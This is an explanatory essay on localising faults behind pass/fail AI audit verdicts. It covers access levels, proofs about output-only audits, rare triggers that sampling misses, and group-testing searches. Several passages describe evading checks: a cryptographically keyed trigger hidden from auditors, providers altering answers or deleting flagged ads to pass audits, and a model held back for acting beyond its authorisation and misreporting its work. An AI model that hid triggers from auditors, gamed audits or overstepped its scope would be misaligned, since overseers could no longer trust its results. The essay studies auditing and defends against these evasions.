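# Turning pass/fail audit verdicts on AI systems into defects that can be located

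## What an audit verdict says and what a repair needs

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of how its developer builds and runs it, against criteria set in advance. The auditor may work for the developer, be an outsider the developer hires, or have no tie to the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) includes regulators, journalists and non-profits in the last group. Some audits check compliance with a law. New York City, for example, requires a yearly bias audit of software that helps employers choose whom to hire. Other audits check a developer's claims or look for weaknesses before a release.

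Many audits end in a pass/fail verdict or a single score, such as the percentage of attacks that produced a harmful answer. Somebody deciding whether to release or buy the system can use that result, but the engineer who has to fix the system mostly cannot, because it doesn't show what is wrong or where. Finding this out is called localisation. The "where" may be an input, a step in the system's work, a component, a mechanism inside the neural network, or an event in the system's history, such as training on a batch of bad data.

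### Why audits end in pass or fail

Part of the reason is statistical. Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test. The system f is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and g scores it against the requirement, so that f complies exactly when g(f) ≤ 0. The auditor starts by presuming, for example, that f complies, runs f on a number of inputs, and drops the presumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The threshold is set so that a compliant system would fail the audit no more often than some agreed tolerance. The auditor can instead presume that f does not comply, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but either way the test has only two possible results.

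How much information this discards depends on g. One of Cen and Alur's examples caps the worst loss at η, with g(f) = max ℓ(f(x), x) − η, where x ranges over a set of inputs and ℓ measures how bad an output is. An auditor who has found a loss above η has also found an input that produces it. The verdict omits that input, although a developer would ask for it first and the auditor could keep it with no extra work. For a group fairness rule, g(f) is the gap between the rates at which, for example, a hiring tool selects two groups of applicants, minus the largest gap allowed. A tool can break such a rule without any single decision being wrong, so the auditor may have no failing case to hand over.

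Another reason is secrecy, since a developer that learns the test questions may train its next version on them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the most advanced developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want companies to promise not to view, retain or train on the auditor's test inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent. That protects the score, but it can also keep the failures from the people who would have to fix them. The proposal also calls for every audit report to recommend fixes. An auditor could serve both aims by disclosing some failing cases and keeping a second set back for the retest.

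Financial auditors faced a similar problem. *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Report* (2017), published by the SEC, the US securities regulator, criticises the standard report on a company's accounts, largely unchanged since the 1940s, for conveying little of what the auditor had learned. The board that sets US auditing standards made the report more informative without giving up the pass/fail opinion, by adding "critical audit matters", important items that had required especially difficult judgement. These help investors see where those judgements were made, but they are not a list of defects, so the parallel is only partial.

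The European Union's *Annex 7* to the AI Act also requires an assessment body that refuses a certificate to give detailed reasons. If the system fails the requirement on training data, the developer must retrain it before applying again. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties on high-risk systems, so they do not apply yet.

### What a verdict is good for

A pass/fail verdict is enough for some decisions, such as stopping a release, that don't require knowing why the model failed. In September 2026, OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope of its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Repairing a model takes more information. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping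 the model within scope and keeping it from giving up lazily when a task gets hard, so a crude fix for one problem could worsen the other.

Scores also allow comparison between systems. Cen and Alur point out that a test that uses only inputs and outputs can run unchanged on systems with quite different internals. But scores are comparable only if the method stays fixed. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people try to make a conversational shopping assistant misbehave, both unaided and with help from AI agents. The average success rate was 4.0% unaided and 14.2% with help. Better attacks may explain much of the increase, but participants judged their own success, and in the assisted sessions they could see an AI detector's assessment when they did so.

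Cen and Alur concede that an audit of this form need not give the developer any guidance on what to do about a failure. Park and colleagues saw this gap when they showed audit results to four professional AI evaluators. One went to the largest category of failures and immediately asked whether the model was at fault or whether a moderation layer, a filter around the model, was missing. Four people is a tiny sample, but almost any engineer would presumably want to know, because the two problems require different work.

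### Five levels of localisation

An auditor can stop at any of five levels, and the level largely determines who can act on the result. The deployer in the table is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a bank.

| Level | What the auditor has found | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Failing case | One concrete input or run on which the system breaks the criterion | The user, who can discard that answer; the developer, who can reproduce it |
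| Trigger | The condition in the input or setting whose presence brings the failure about | The user, who can avoid it; the deployer, who can block it |
| Step or component | The point in a run where the error enters, or the part of the system that puts it there | The deployer, who can switch the part off; the developer, who can mend it |
| Internal mechanism | The computation inside the neural network that produces the error | The developer, or anyone else who holds the network's weights |
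| Origin | The training data, reward, code change or setting that introduced the fault | The developer, or the deployer if the setting was its own |

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a medication assistant made up of a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and a small tool that converts weights to kilograms. A nurse types in the patient's details. The model sends the weight to the tool, multiplies the converted weight by the dose per kilogram, and writes out a recommendation. An auditor tests the assistant on 500 test patients and will pass it if at most 1% of the doses are off by more than a tenth. The assistant fails because 60 doses, or 12%, are off by more than that. The verdict gives the hospital good reason to stop using the assistant, but the developer can't tell from it which part to examine.

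Now the auditor hands over one of the 60. The patient weighs 220 lb, the drug calls for 2 mg per kilogram, and the assistant recommended 440 mg. Since 220 lb is about 100 kg, the right dose was 200 mg. People also make this mistake. *Recommendations to Weigh Patients and Document Metric Weights* (2018), from the US medication-error council NCC MERP, uses the same figures as a warning. In a Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory analysis of 479 wrong-weight reports, 129 involved confusing pounds with kilograms.

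A single bad answer could be caused by the drug, the patient's age or the high weight. To find out which, the auditor uses counterfactual edits, controlled changes to one part of an input that test whether the behaviour changes. Changing the drug or age leaves the overdose in place. Replacing "220 lb" with "100 kg" removes it, and writing "220 pounds" brings it back, so the abbreviation is not the cause. All 60 failures have weights in pounds, and none of the other 440 cases does. The trigger is a weight in pounds, and every such patient gets about 2.2 times the proper dose. At this stage, people who have never seen the code can already prevent harm. The nurse can enter kilograms, and the hospital can make the form accept only kilograms, in line with NCC MERP's advice that screens should prompt for metric weights.

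The factor of 2.2 suggests a missed conversion, but either the model or the tool could have missed it. The auditor has to read the log of the run to find out which, and that takes a different skill from noticing that the answer is wrong. The log shows that the model sent the tool 220 with the unit "lb", the tool returned 220 kg, and the model correctly multiplied 220 by 2. So the error is in the conversion tool, which treats pounds as kilograms.

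The developer finds the origin in the code history. Three weeks earlier, an update had renamed the tool's field for the unit. The model kept sending the unit under the old name, so the tool found nothing under the new one and defaulted to kilograms. Separate tests of the model and the tool, each using that part's own field name, would have passed. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors about this pattern, which they call "safe components, unsafe assembly". Once the developer knows about the update, it hardly matters whether the fault was the tool's default unit or the model's outdated instructions. The developer can also check what else the update renamed.

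Finding this defect did not require looking inside the neural network. But if the tool had returned 100 kg and the model had still written 440 mg, the fault would be in the network, perhaps in a computation that gives the number in the nurse's message more influence than the number from the tool. The tool's code history would not help locate that fault.

### Checking the repair

So far the developer has only a suspected cause. A repair test changes that cause and checks that the failure stops and other behaviour is unharmed. Here the developer restores the old field name and reruns the 60 failing cases, along with new cases that have weights in pounds and were not used in the search. The developer also reruns the 440 cases with weights in kilograms, whose doses should not change, and tests any other product that relies on the same tool. Temporarily putting the faulty version back should make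 the overdoses return. If it does not, something else changed in the meantime.

Several worse repairs would pass a weaker test. The developer could train the model on the 60 failing cases with the correct answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call training on problematic examples the main remedy that input-output testing makes possible, but warn that it can leave the underlying problem in place and create new ones. The developer could also instruct the model to divide pounds by 2.2 before passing the number to the tool. All 60 cases would then pass, but if another engineer later fixed the tool and the model still labelled the number "lb", the assistant would convert the weight twice and recommend 91 mg for a patient who needs 200 mg. A filter that refused every message mentioning pounds would also stop the overdoses, but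 12% of the test patients would get no answer.

Testing a repair requires the original failure in a form that someone can run again. One practitioner whom Park and colleagues interviewed asked for the ability to replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix, which means keeping the full sequence of inputs and not only a summary of the finding. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes the retest part of the audit's outcome. One of its six states is a conditional pass, with a deadline and a named manager responsible for the repair. When that manager reports the work complete, the auditors check only the repair in a follow-up, and the restrictions lift only when the audit reaches the state "Remediation Verified".

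### What each kind of access can reach

How much access outside auditors should get is disputed, but the medication example gives some idea of what each kind is for. With black-box access, as Casper and colleagues define it, the auditor can only choose inputs and see outputs. This is enough to find the failing case and the trigger, since every counterfactual edit above requires only submitting text and reading the reply. But the auditor can't tell whether the fault is in the model or the tool, and may not even know that there is a tool.

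Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words or part of the network's internal activity. Probabilities alone would not help the auditor much here, though they might show that the model was confident about 440 mg. Brundage and colleagues also count samples of internal logs as grey-box access, and an auditor can identify the component directly from a log that includes the call to the tool.

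Finding a fault in an internal mechanism requires white-box access, which lets the auditor read and alter the network's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and its internal activity on any input. Two common tools are the probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from that activity, and the sparse autoencoder, which splits the activity into many features that people can try to name, with only a few active at once. If the fault lay in the network, an auditor might train a probe to see whether the activity distinguishes pounds from kilograms, or look for a feature that becomes active on quantities in pounds. In the original example, the fault is outside the network, so the auditor could study the network for months and find only correct arithmetic.

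Outside-the-box access covers the material around the system: training data, code, documentation, logs and internal test results. An auditor can use the logs to find the component and the code history to find the origin. Definitions vary, and Brundage and colleagues put training data under white-box access, so readers need to check what an audit report means by "white-box access". Records also don't replace running the system. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit, partly because the same training data or procedure can yield models that behave differently. The renamed field would also be hard to find from records alone, because it would sit in the code history among hundreds of harmless edits, and an auditor who did not yet know about the pounds would have no reason to examine it.

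## What can be proved about audits that see only outputs

The auditor of the medication assistant could find the trigger by editing text and reading the replies, but needed a log to find the faulty component. Computer scientists have studied what an auditor can learn from replies alone, and their results show that no choice of questions would have removed the need for the log. They have also worked out how many questions some audits take and how much a company can cheat. Most of the proofs concern classifiers, which give a yes-or-no answer about a list of numbers, such as the figures in a loan application, so not all of them apply to chatbots.

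### Faults that no question can reveal

The basic concept is testability, which Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) define in *XAudit*. Let H be the set of all models the audited system could be, and let s(h) be a score from 0 to 1 for the degree to which a model h has some property. The property is testable if any two models in H that give the same output on every input also have the same score. If a property is not testable, H contains two models that give the same output on every input but have different scores, so an auditor who submitted every possible input still could not tell which of the two was being audited.

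Two medication assistants could reply identically to every message a nurse could type, including giving the same overdose for patients weighed in pounds, but have different defects. One might have a conversion tool that labels pounds as kilograms, while the other has a working tool whose result the network doesn't use. An audit that sees only outputs therefore can't test whether the fault is in the tool. It can't test for the fault's origin either, because an update that renamed a field could produce a system with the same outputs as one trained on examples with unconverted patient weights. Yadav and colleagues describe a similar limit. Their methods don't apply to audits of privacy or data deletion, because those audits concern the algorithm that trained the model, not the finished model.

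An audit that sees only outputs can, in principle, identify failing cases and triggers, because both are defined solely by inputs and outputs. If one assistant overdoses patients whenever their weight is given in pounds, any other assistant that gives the same replies to the same inputs does too.

The definition depends on H, which leaves some room for locating faults from outputs. An auditor who knows how the developer built the system may be able to shrink H until no two models in it behave the same but have different faults. In the medication example, the factor of 2.2 pointed to a missed conversion because few other plausible mistakes produce that number. But this inference relies on outside knowledge, and it is weaker for a large neural network, where very different internal computations can give the same outputs. An audit of outputs can suggest a mechanism or an origin, but someone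 with more access has to confirm it.

### How many questions it takes

Yadav and colleagues work out how many queries an auditor needs to test one testable property, feature sensitivity. A model is sensitive to a feature if changing that feature of the input can change the model's answer. An auditor might test this for an applicant's postcode, which can stand in for race. In each round, the auditor sends an input, and the provider (the company that holds the model) returns the model's label and, if both sides have agreed on it, an explanation. The auditor then either continues or stops with a Yes or a No.

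The score s is the share of "responsive pairs" among all pairs of inputs that differ only in the chosen feature. A pair is responsive if its two inputs get different labels. Yadav and colleagues require the auditor to answer Yes with probability at least 1 − δ if s is above a threshold ε, and always to answer No if s is 0. They guarantee nothing when s is between 0 and ε, because an auditor with a limited number of questions cannot reliably detect a dependence that almost never shows.

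Random testing meets this standard for any kind of model. The auditor draws pairs at random and answers Yes if any pair is responsive. If s is above ε, each pair fails to respond with probability below 1 − ε, so the probability that all m pairs fail is below (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). Setting this last bound to δ gives m = (1/ε)·log(1/δ). To have a 95% chance of detecting a dependence that shows in 1% of pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs, or 600 queries. The auditor can give the developer a counterfactual edit to rerun after a Yes, but only the number of pairs tested after a No.

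Explanations can drastically reduce the number of queries an audit needs. One example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the sum is high enough. If the provider explains a decision by returning the closest counterfactual, the nearest input that gets the other label, the auditor needs only one query to tell whether a feature matters.

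Suppose a lender approves an applicant when 3 × income + 4 × savings is above 25, in some suitable units, and gives the postcode no weight. The auditor submits income 6, savings 8 and postcode 7, which scores 50, and the lender approves. The closest counterfactual is income 3, savings 4 and postcode 7, which scores exactly 25. The difference between the two inputs is (3, 4, 0), the same as the weights. The difference is always a multiple of the weights, because a flat surface separates the approved inputs from the refused ones, and the shortest path to that surface is at right angles to it, which is the direction of the weights. A feature's difference is therefore zero exactly when its weight is zero.

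In this case the auditor learns more than the Yes or No that the protocol asks for, because the difference also shows that savings count a third more than income. The auditor can learn this about the model's mechanism without looking inside the model because, in this H, the outputs determine the weights up to a common factor. Without explanations, learning the weights would take a number of queries that grows as d·log(1/ε), where d is the number of features.

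In a large network, the surface between the two labels is curved, and only half of the argument holds. Suppose the closest counterfactual differs from the original input in the postcode. Changing the postcode back gives an input even closer to the original, so it must have the original label. This new input and the counterfactual differ only in the postcode but get different labels, which makes them a responsive pair. A difference in the feature therefore proves sensitivity for any model, and the auditor can confirm it with two more queries. But if the postcode is the same in both the original and the counterfactual, the auditor has learned only that reaching the closest counterfactual from this one input didn't require changing the postcode. Because the surface is curved, changing the postcode may still change the label for other inputs.

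The closest counterfactual can also be hard to find in practice. For a large network, finding the nearest input with a different label is the same problem as finding the smallest adversarial change, a small alteration that fools the model. For some kinds of model, it is computationally hard even to check that a proposed counterfactual is the closest. For a language model, it isn't obvious what "closest" means, because messages have no natural distance between them. The one-query result is best read as showing how much a truthful explanation can help when the model is very simple.

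Other explanations can be much less useful. An anchor explanation is a box around the input within which all, or nearly all, other inputs get the same label. A provider can supply anchors that are accurate but don't help the auditor. For example, if a linear classifier compares the weighted sum of the features with zero, multiplying every feature by the same positive number never changes the label. An auditor who has the label therefore learns nothing new from an anchor made up only of such multiples. With these worst-case anchors, the number of queries again grows as d·log(1/ε), about the same as with no explanation.

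Ordinary anchors did better in experiments. With anchors, Yadav and colleagues learned a linear classifier on a dataset of adult incomes to a lower error, using fewer than half the queries they needed without them. They also audited decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, and used the path through the tree as the explanation. In the worst case the auditor has to explore the whole tree, but on the largest tree for a credit-default dataset, which had 1,030 nodes, the auditor needed 54 queries on average, while random testing needed 905.

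### Explanations the auditor cannot trust

These savings assume that the provider is truthful. Yadav and colleagues concede that an auditor cannot detect when all the labels and explanations come from a different model. They suggest that the provider give the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries.

A provider might also give true labels and false explanations, for example because the auditor already knows some of the labels. The auditor can check the explanations, but this may take more testing than the explanations save. Verifying an anchor's stated precision to within Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. Random testing without any explanation needs only on the order of 1/Δ pairs to find a dependence that shows in a fraction Δ of them. Leaving constants aside, for Δ = 0.01 that is 10,000 samples against 100 pairs. An auditor with reason to distrust the provider is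 therefore better off ignoring the anchors.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study people with even less power, such as rejected job applicants who pool the decisions and explanations they received. Each explanation gives a region around one person's data and a simple rule that supposedly matches the model inside that region. To check the rule, the group needs other people whose data fall within the same region. Let λ be the probability that a random person's data fall within the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases the group needs grows roughly as 1/λ, and that a number of that order is enough.

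λ can be tiny when there are many features. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear rule either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. The company could make up its explanations, and the applicants would probably never hold two cases that exposed it.

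An auditor with black-box access is better off than these applicants because the auditor can submit new inputs from inside the region. This requires the explanation to specify the region's boundary, which popular methods often leave implicit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that trust requires an outside auditor with more access to the model. They add that passing their check does not guarantee that an explanation is trustworthy, since a rule can match the model closely and still mislead in some other way.

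Explanations given honestly can mislead too. Feature attribution methods give each feature a number meant to reflect its contribution to the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are complete and linear, two properties their designers usually advertise as strengths. A method is complete if the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate effects of each feature, each number depends only on that feature's own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, have both properties.

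Even when a model has only one feature, an attribution that satisfies completeness may not show an auditor how the score changes near the applicant's income. Suppose a credit model uses only income and gives a score of 0.6 both at the baseline income of 20,000 and at the applicant's income of 50,000. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Yet the score could be rising steeply, falling steeply or not changing at 50,000, because the attribution depends only on the difference between the scores at the applicant's income and the distant baseline.

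Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for moderately rich sets of models, including ordinary neural networks, no way of reading such attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds when the feature changes. This applies to the questions auditors would most like to ask, such as whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. They point to an analysis of clinical trials that took attributions near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival, which doesn't follow in general. More access to the network doesn't remove the problem, since it also affects Integrated Gradients, which uses gradients that an auditor with only black-box access can't see.

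This is a worst-case result, and it does not apply to linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments on eight standard datasets. They propose instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on altered inputs. For an auditor, this means the plain counterfactual edit is the more reliable tool, even though it takes more queries and does not produce a chart of important features.

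### Triggers too rare to find by sampling

An auditor can only edit a suspicious feature after suspecting it. If nobody has thought of pounds, the auditor samples test inputs and hopes that some of them fail. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how long that takes, with the same reasoning as for random pairs. Suppose the trigger is present in a fraction ε of test inputs and the auditor draws m inputs independently. All of them miss the trigger with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−mε). To keep this probability at or below η, it is enough that e^(−mε) ≤ η. Taking logarithms gives

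m ≥ ln(1/η)/ε.

Suppose a trigger is present in 1 of 10,000 inputs and an auditor wants a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Then η is 0.05, and the formula gives 29,958 inputs, close to the exact minimum of 29,956. That many tests produce about three failing cases on average, and the auditor still has to work out the trigger from them. A service that handled a million similar requests a day would meet the trigger about 100 times daily.

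The problem is worse when a trigger is rare in the tests but common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows. Let δ now stand for the trigger's frequency in use, and let L be the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs with and without the trigger. If a safe model and an unsafe one behave identically whenever the trigger is absent, and all m test inputs miss the trigger, the auditor sees the same answers from both models, although their true risks differ by at least δL. Any estimate of the risk must therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

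Srivastava uses this to derive a bound for passive auditors, who draw their inputs at random from the test data. After m tests, the expected error in the estimated risk is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m for at least one of the two models. If ε = 1/10,000, δ = 0.1 and L = 1, the unsafe model causes harm in a tenth of real uses, and the bound is about 2.3 percentage points after 1,000 tests and about 0.12 after 30,000.

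Srivastava also treats adaptive auditors, who choose each input based on earlier answers. The bound for them is (εL/4)(1 − mε). The proof uses a hash function, a rule that scatters the trigger over the inputs as if at random. Each new input then contains the trigger with probability ε regardless of what the auditor has learned, so m inputs find it with probability at most mε. The bound is weak because it contains ε where the passive bound has δ. For a trigger rate of 1 in 10,000, the error it guarantees is at most 1 in 40,000, and the bound guarantees nothing once m reaches 1/ε.

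Srivastava has to add cryptography to get a trigger that is rare in tests, common in use and out of reach of any feasible search. The model misbehaves only on inputs that carry a matching code. People on the deployment side can produce the code with a secret key, but the auditor, who lacks the key, cannot compute it in any reasonable time. The protection would fail if the auditor could even evaluate the function that matches codes to inputs. A saboteur might build such a trigger, but Srivastava says that these are worst-case constructions and do not show that ordinary trained models behave this way. An accidental fault like the one with pounds has a pattern that a search can follow. Once an auditor has a failing case, isolating its cause usually takes far fewer tests than finding the case did.

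Srivastava contrasts these limits with what an auditor can do with white-box access and a probe that detects the hidden condition. Let γ be the probe's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, so γ is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one. Srivastava gives (18/(γ²r²))·ln(12/η) as a sufficient number of samples, both from the tests and from deployment, to estimate the risk in use to within r.

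The comparison favors this auditor, who may sample inputs from deployment while the black-box auditor may not. Such inputs are a large advantage even without a probe. By a standard inequality, an auditor who could score the system's outputs on them could average 738 scores to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The derivation also has a gap. In correcting for the probe's mistakes, Srivastava obtains the harm on triggered inputs multiplied by the trigger's frequency, but then drops the frequency, so the stated number of samples remains unproved.

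Even if the gap were repaired, the result would be about estimating how much harm a system does, not locating the fault. The probe requires someone to already know which hidden condition to look for, and experiments would have to show whether auditors can get good probes in practice.

### Companies that want to pass

A provider can also deliberately cause an audit to miss a fault. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a company that answers honestly during the audit and changes its model afterwards. The auditor can repeat the old questions, so the company has to keep those answers the same, but it can change all the others. The paper audits group fairness, measured by the gap between two groups' approval rates.

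In their definition, the auditor knows the set H of models and has the model's answers on a set S of inputs. The models in H that agree with all those answers form the "version space", and the company can switch to any of them without contradicting the answers it gave. The audit is ε-manipulation-proof if the auditor's estimate of the gap is within ε of the true gap of every model in the version space.

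An accurate audit can fail this test badly. Suppose a lender refuses everybody in one group, and the other group has 200 people. The auditor checks 100 of those 200 at random, finds that 50 were approved, and estimates the group's approval rate at 50%, which is probably close. If H allows any pattern of decisions, the lender can afterwards change its decisions on the other 100 in any way, so the group's true approval rate can end up anywhere from 25% to 75%.

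An auditor who knows the model is of a simple kind can do better by choosing inputs whose answers rule out as many troublesome models as possible. Yan and Zhang describe the best such procedure, which takes far too much computation to be practical, and a faster one that comes close.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that this advantage vanishes when the model is flexible enough. Suppose that H contains every possible pattern of decisions, and that the auditor has tested a fraction p of one group and q of the other. The gap can then still vary over a range of width 2 − (p + q). If the auditor tests a tenth of each group, for example, that width is 1.8 out of a possible 2. The range is this wide because the model's answer about one person doesn't constrain its answer about anybody else, so the company can approve everyone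 untested in one group and refuse everyone untested in the other, or the reverse. The range depends on how many people the auditor tests in each group, not on which people, so no strategy for choosing them beats random sampling.

No real model can produce every pattern, but Godinot and colleagues extend the result to models that can fit arbitrary answers on a limited set of inputs and remain accurate elsewhere, as many large models can. They also measured the room for manipulation in four kinds of classifier on three datasets, with a tenth of the data as the audit set, and found that it grew with the model's flexibility. It was very small for linear models on the two larger datasets, and close to the maximum of 2 for the most flexible classifiers on two of the three datasets. None of the classifiers was a language model, and the largest dataset had about 22,000 entries, so the theorem is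 a stronger reason than the experiments to expect this problem in large networks.

Targeted search can still help an auditor a great deal in finding a fault. One failing case proves that the fault exists, whatever the company does with the other inputs. The theorem is about a different task, certifying a rate when the company is free to change every untested decision. In that setting, a sample with no failures cannot prove that the model has no faults elsewhere, however well the auditor targets the tests.

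*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) shows that the company can always widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s_max, where N is the number of people whose decisions it could flip to widen the gap, B is the number of people the auditor can test, and s_max is the size of the larger group. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and the model approves 600 in the favoured group and 500 in the other. The company could widen the gap by approving any of the 400 it refused in the first group or refusing any of the 500 it approved in the second, so N is 900. If the auditor tests 200 people, the company can still widen the gap by 700/1,000, from 10 percentage points to 80, even if all 200 are among those 900. When the groups are equal in size, as here, the bound is exact.

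Such a company would ruin its own lending decisions, which Verma and colleagues' worst case allows. When they restricted the company to particular kinds of classifier, it could widen the gap less than the theory permits. Larger audits still reduced the manipulation but did not eliminate it.

A cruder trick is to lie during the audit itself. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) recounts a Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, which lets regulators search for fraudulent ads. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were searching for, ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up. The regulators therefore saw fewer fraudulent ads than Japanese users would have seen under other search terms.

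A company may need only a few false answers to pass a fairness audit. If the auditor tests 400 people, half from each group, and the gap between the groups is 1 percentage point above the limit, the company can pass by changing two answers. To catch false answers, the auditor can include questions whose true answers it already knows, for instance from using the public service as an ordinary customer. But if only two of the 400 answers are false, these questions will probably miss both.

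The 2026 paper proposes hiding the auditor's questions from the company. The two agree on a large set of candidates, say 2,000 people, and the company commits to an answer for each. The auditor then retrieves 400 of the answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents the company from seeing which entries the auditor reads. The company therefore has to make the whole set look fair. By the paper's formula, a company that wants a 95% chance of passing would change about 220 of the 2,000 answers to hide the same excess of 1 point. With five planted questions, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, the chance of catching the company rises from 2% to about 37%.

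Those figures somewhat overstate the protocol's strength. The formula gives a number of false answers that is enough for the company to pass with that probability, but the paper doesn't prove that the company needs that many. A company willing to accept a roughly even chance of passing could change about ten answers. The formula also assumes that the company aims for a gap 21 points below the permitted one, which is impossible when the permitted gap is smaller than 21 points. Godinot and colleagues report that hiding the questions often roughly doubles the chance of detection on three real datasets, but they calculate this from the same formula. The gain nearly disappears when one group is very small. On a hate-speech dataset in which the smaller group makes up about 8% of the candidates, detection remains very unlikely even with 50 planted questions.

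The auditor's prior knowledge also needs to stay secret. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor collects examples whose correct answers are independently known. A company that alters its answers to look fair will tend to get more of these examples wrong, and the auditor flags it if it makes too many errors. This assumes that the company's real model is accurate, since otherwise an honest company with a poor model would look dishonest. But if the company knows what the auditor expects, it can always choose answers that are fair and match those expectations, and the auditor will judge it honest. So an auditor who discloses failing cases to help with repairs has a further reason to keep some labelled examples private, besides the risk that the developer trains on them.

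### Mapping bias without identifying the model

The proofs don't require an audit to end in a number or a yes or no, although most of these audits do. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents an audit that uses only queries and also reports in which regions of the input space the bias is high or low. For a lender, such a region might be young applicants with short credit histories. The auditor starts from a pool of realistic inputs, chooses queries one after another, and learns functions, called bias probes, that compare the model's outputs across groups. The idea comes from the probes that read a network's internal activity, but bias probes use only outputs. The report also shows which group the model favours in each comparison. One version of the method still works when the provider falsifies some of the comparisons, as long as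 the probability of falsifying each one is below one half.

A violation of a group fairness rule may involve no single wrong decision, so a region of this kind is perhaps the nearest thing to a failing case. The developer can check how well the training data cover the region and retest it after a repair. In their experiments, Ajarra and Basu could estimate the bias accurately while several different models still fitted all the answers. They count this as an advantage, because a provider can submit to the audit without revealing its model. But because the answers don't identify a single model, a developer who receives the map must still use its own access to find which computation produces the bias.

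## Searching for failing inputs and narrowing them to a trigger

One pass/fail verdict carries little information, but a tester who decides what each test covers can combine several verdicts to locate a fault. Suppose a system has 1,000 parts, one of them is faulty, and the tester can switch parts on and off. The tester runs the system with 500 parts on. If it fails, the faulty part is among those 500; otherwise, it is among the other 500. Repeating this narrows the candidates to 250, then 125, and so on, until the tenth test leaves only the faulty part.

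Mathematicians call this group testing. *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* (2014) defines a test as positive exactly when the tested group includes a defective item. The items can be anything the tester can include or leave out, such as code updates, documents that a chatbot consults, or batches of training data.

### How many tests a search needs

A counting argument gives the minimum. If d of n parts are faulty, the number of possible sets of faulty parts is C(n, d), the number of ways to choose d things from n. T yes/no tests can produce at most 2^T different sequences of results. If two possible sets led to the same sequence, the tester could not tell them apart, so there must be at least as many sequences as sets. That means 2^T ≥ C(n, d), or

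T ≥ log₂ C(n, d).

*Group Testing* (2019) calls this the counting bound. For one fault in 1,000 parts, log₂ 1,000 is 9.97, so the tester needs 10 tests, and halving takes 10. For three faults there are 166,167,000 possible sets, so the bound is 28 tests. Halving takes 30, because the tester finds one faulty part in 10 tests, leaves it switched off, and repeats the search twice.

Stopping a search a few tests early can make finding every fault very unlikely. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) shows that the chance of finding all d faults among n items in T tests is at most 2^T / C(n, d). With three faults among 1,000 items, the chance is at most 81% after 27 tests and at most 0.6% after 20.

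*Adaptive Group Testing as Channel Coding with Feedback* (Aldridge, 2012) proves that choosing each test based on earlier results does not lower the bound. For a single fault, the tester can choose all ten tests in advance. The tester numbers the parts from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits, and in the k-th test switches on every part whose k-th digit is 1. The ten verdicts give the binary digits of the faulty part's number. All ten tests can run at the same time, which is useful when each test is slow, for example because it involves retraining a model.

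Many AI systems give different outputs on repeated runs of the same input, which complicates the search. Suppose the fault shows in 30% of the runs that include the faulty part, and never in other runs. A single run would miss it 70% of the time. If the tester repeats each step 15 times and counts it as positive after any failure, the chance of missing the fault at that step is 0.7^15, or about 0.47%. Ten steps would take up to 150 runs, with at most a 4.7% chance of any mistake. The tester often needs fewer runs if they move on as soon as a failure appears. If the system also fails occasionally without the faulty part, one failure is not enough to decide a step, and the tester has to compare failure rates, which takes more runs.

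All this assumes that the tester can switch parts off separately, which black-box access rarely allows. The auditor of the medication assistant can't disconnect the conversion tool or undo an update, but the developer can test earlier versions. If the overdoses began with one of 1,000 updates, the developer could run the failing case on the version that followed the 500th update, then on the version halfway through the remaining candidates, and so on. Ten runs would find the update that renamed the field, even though it looked harmless. But the developer needs a failing case to start this search.

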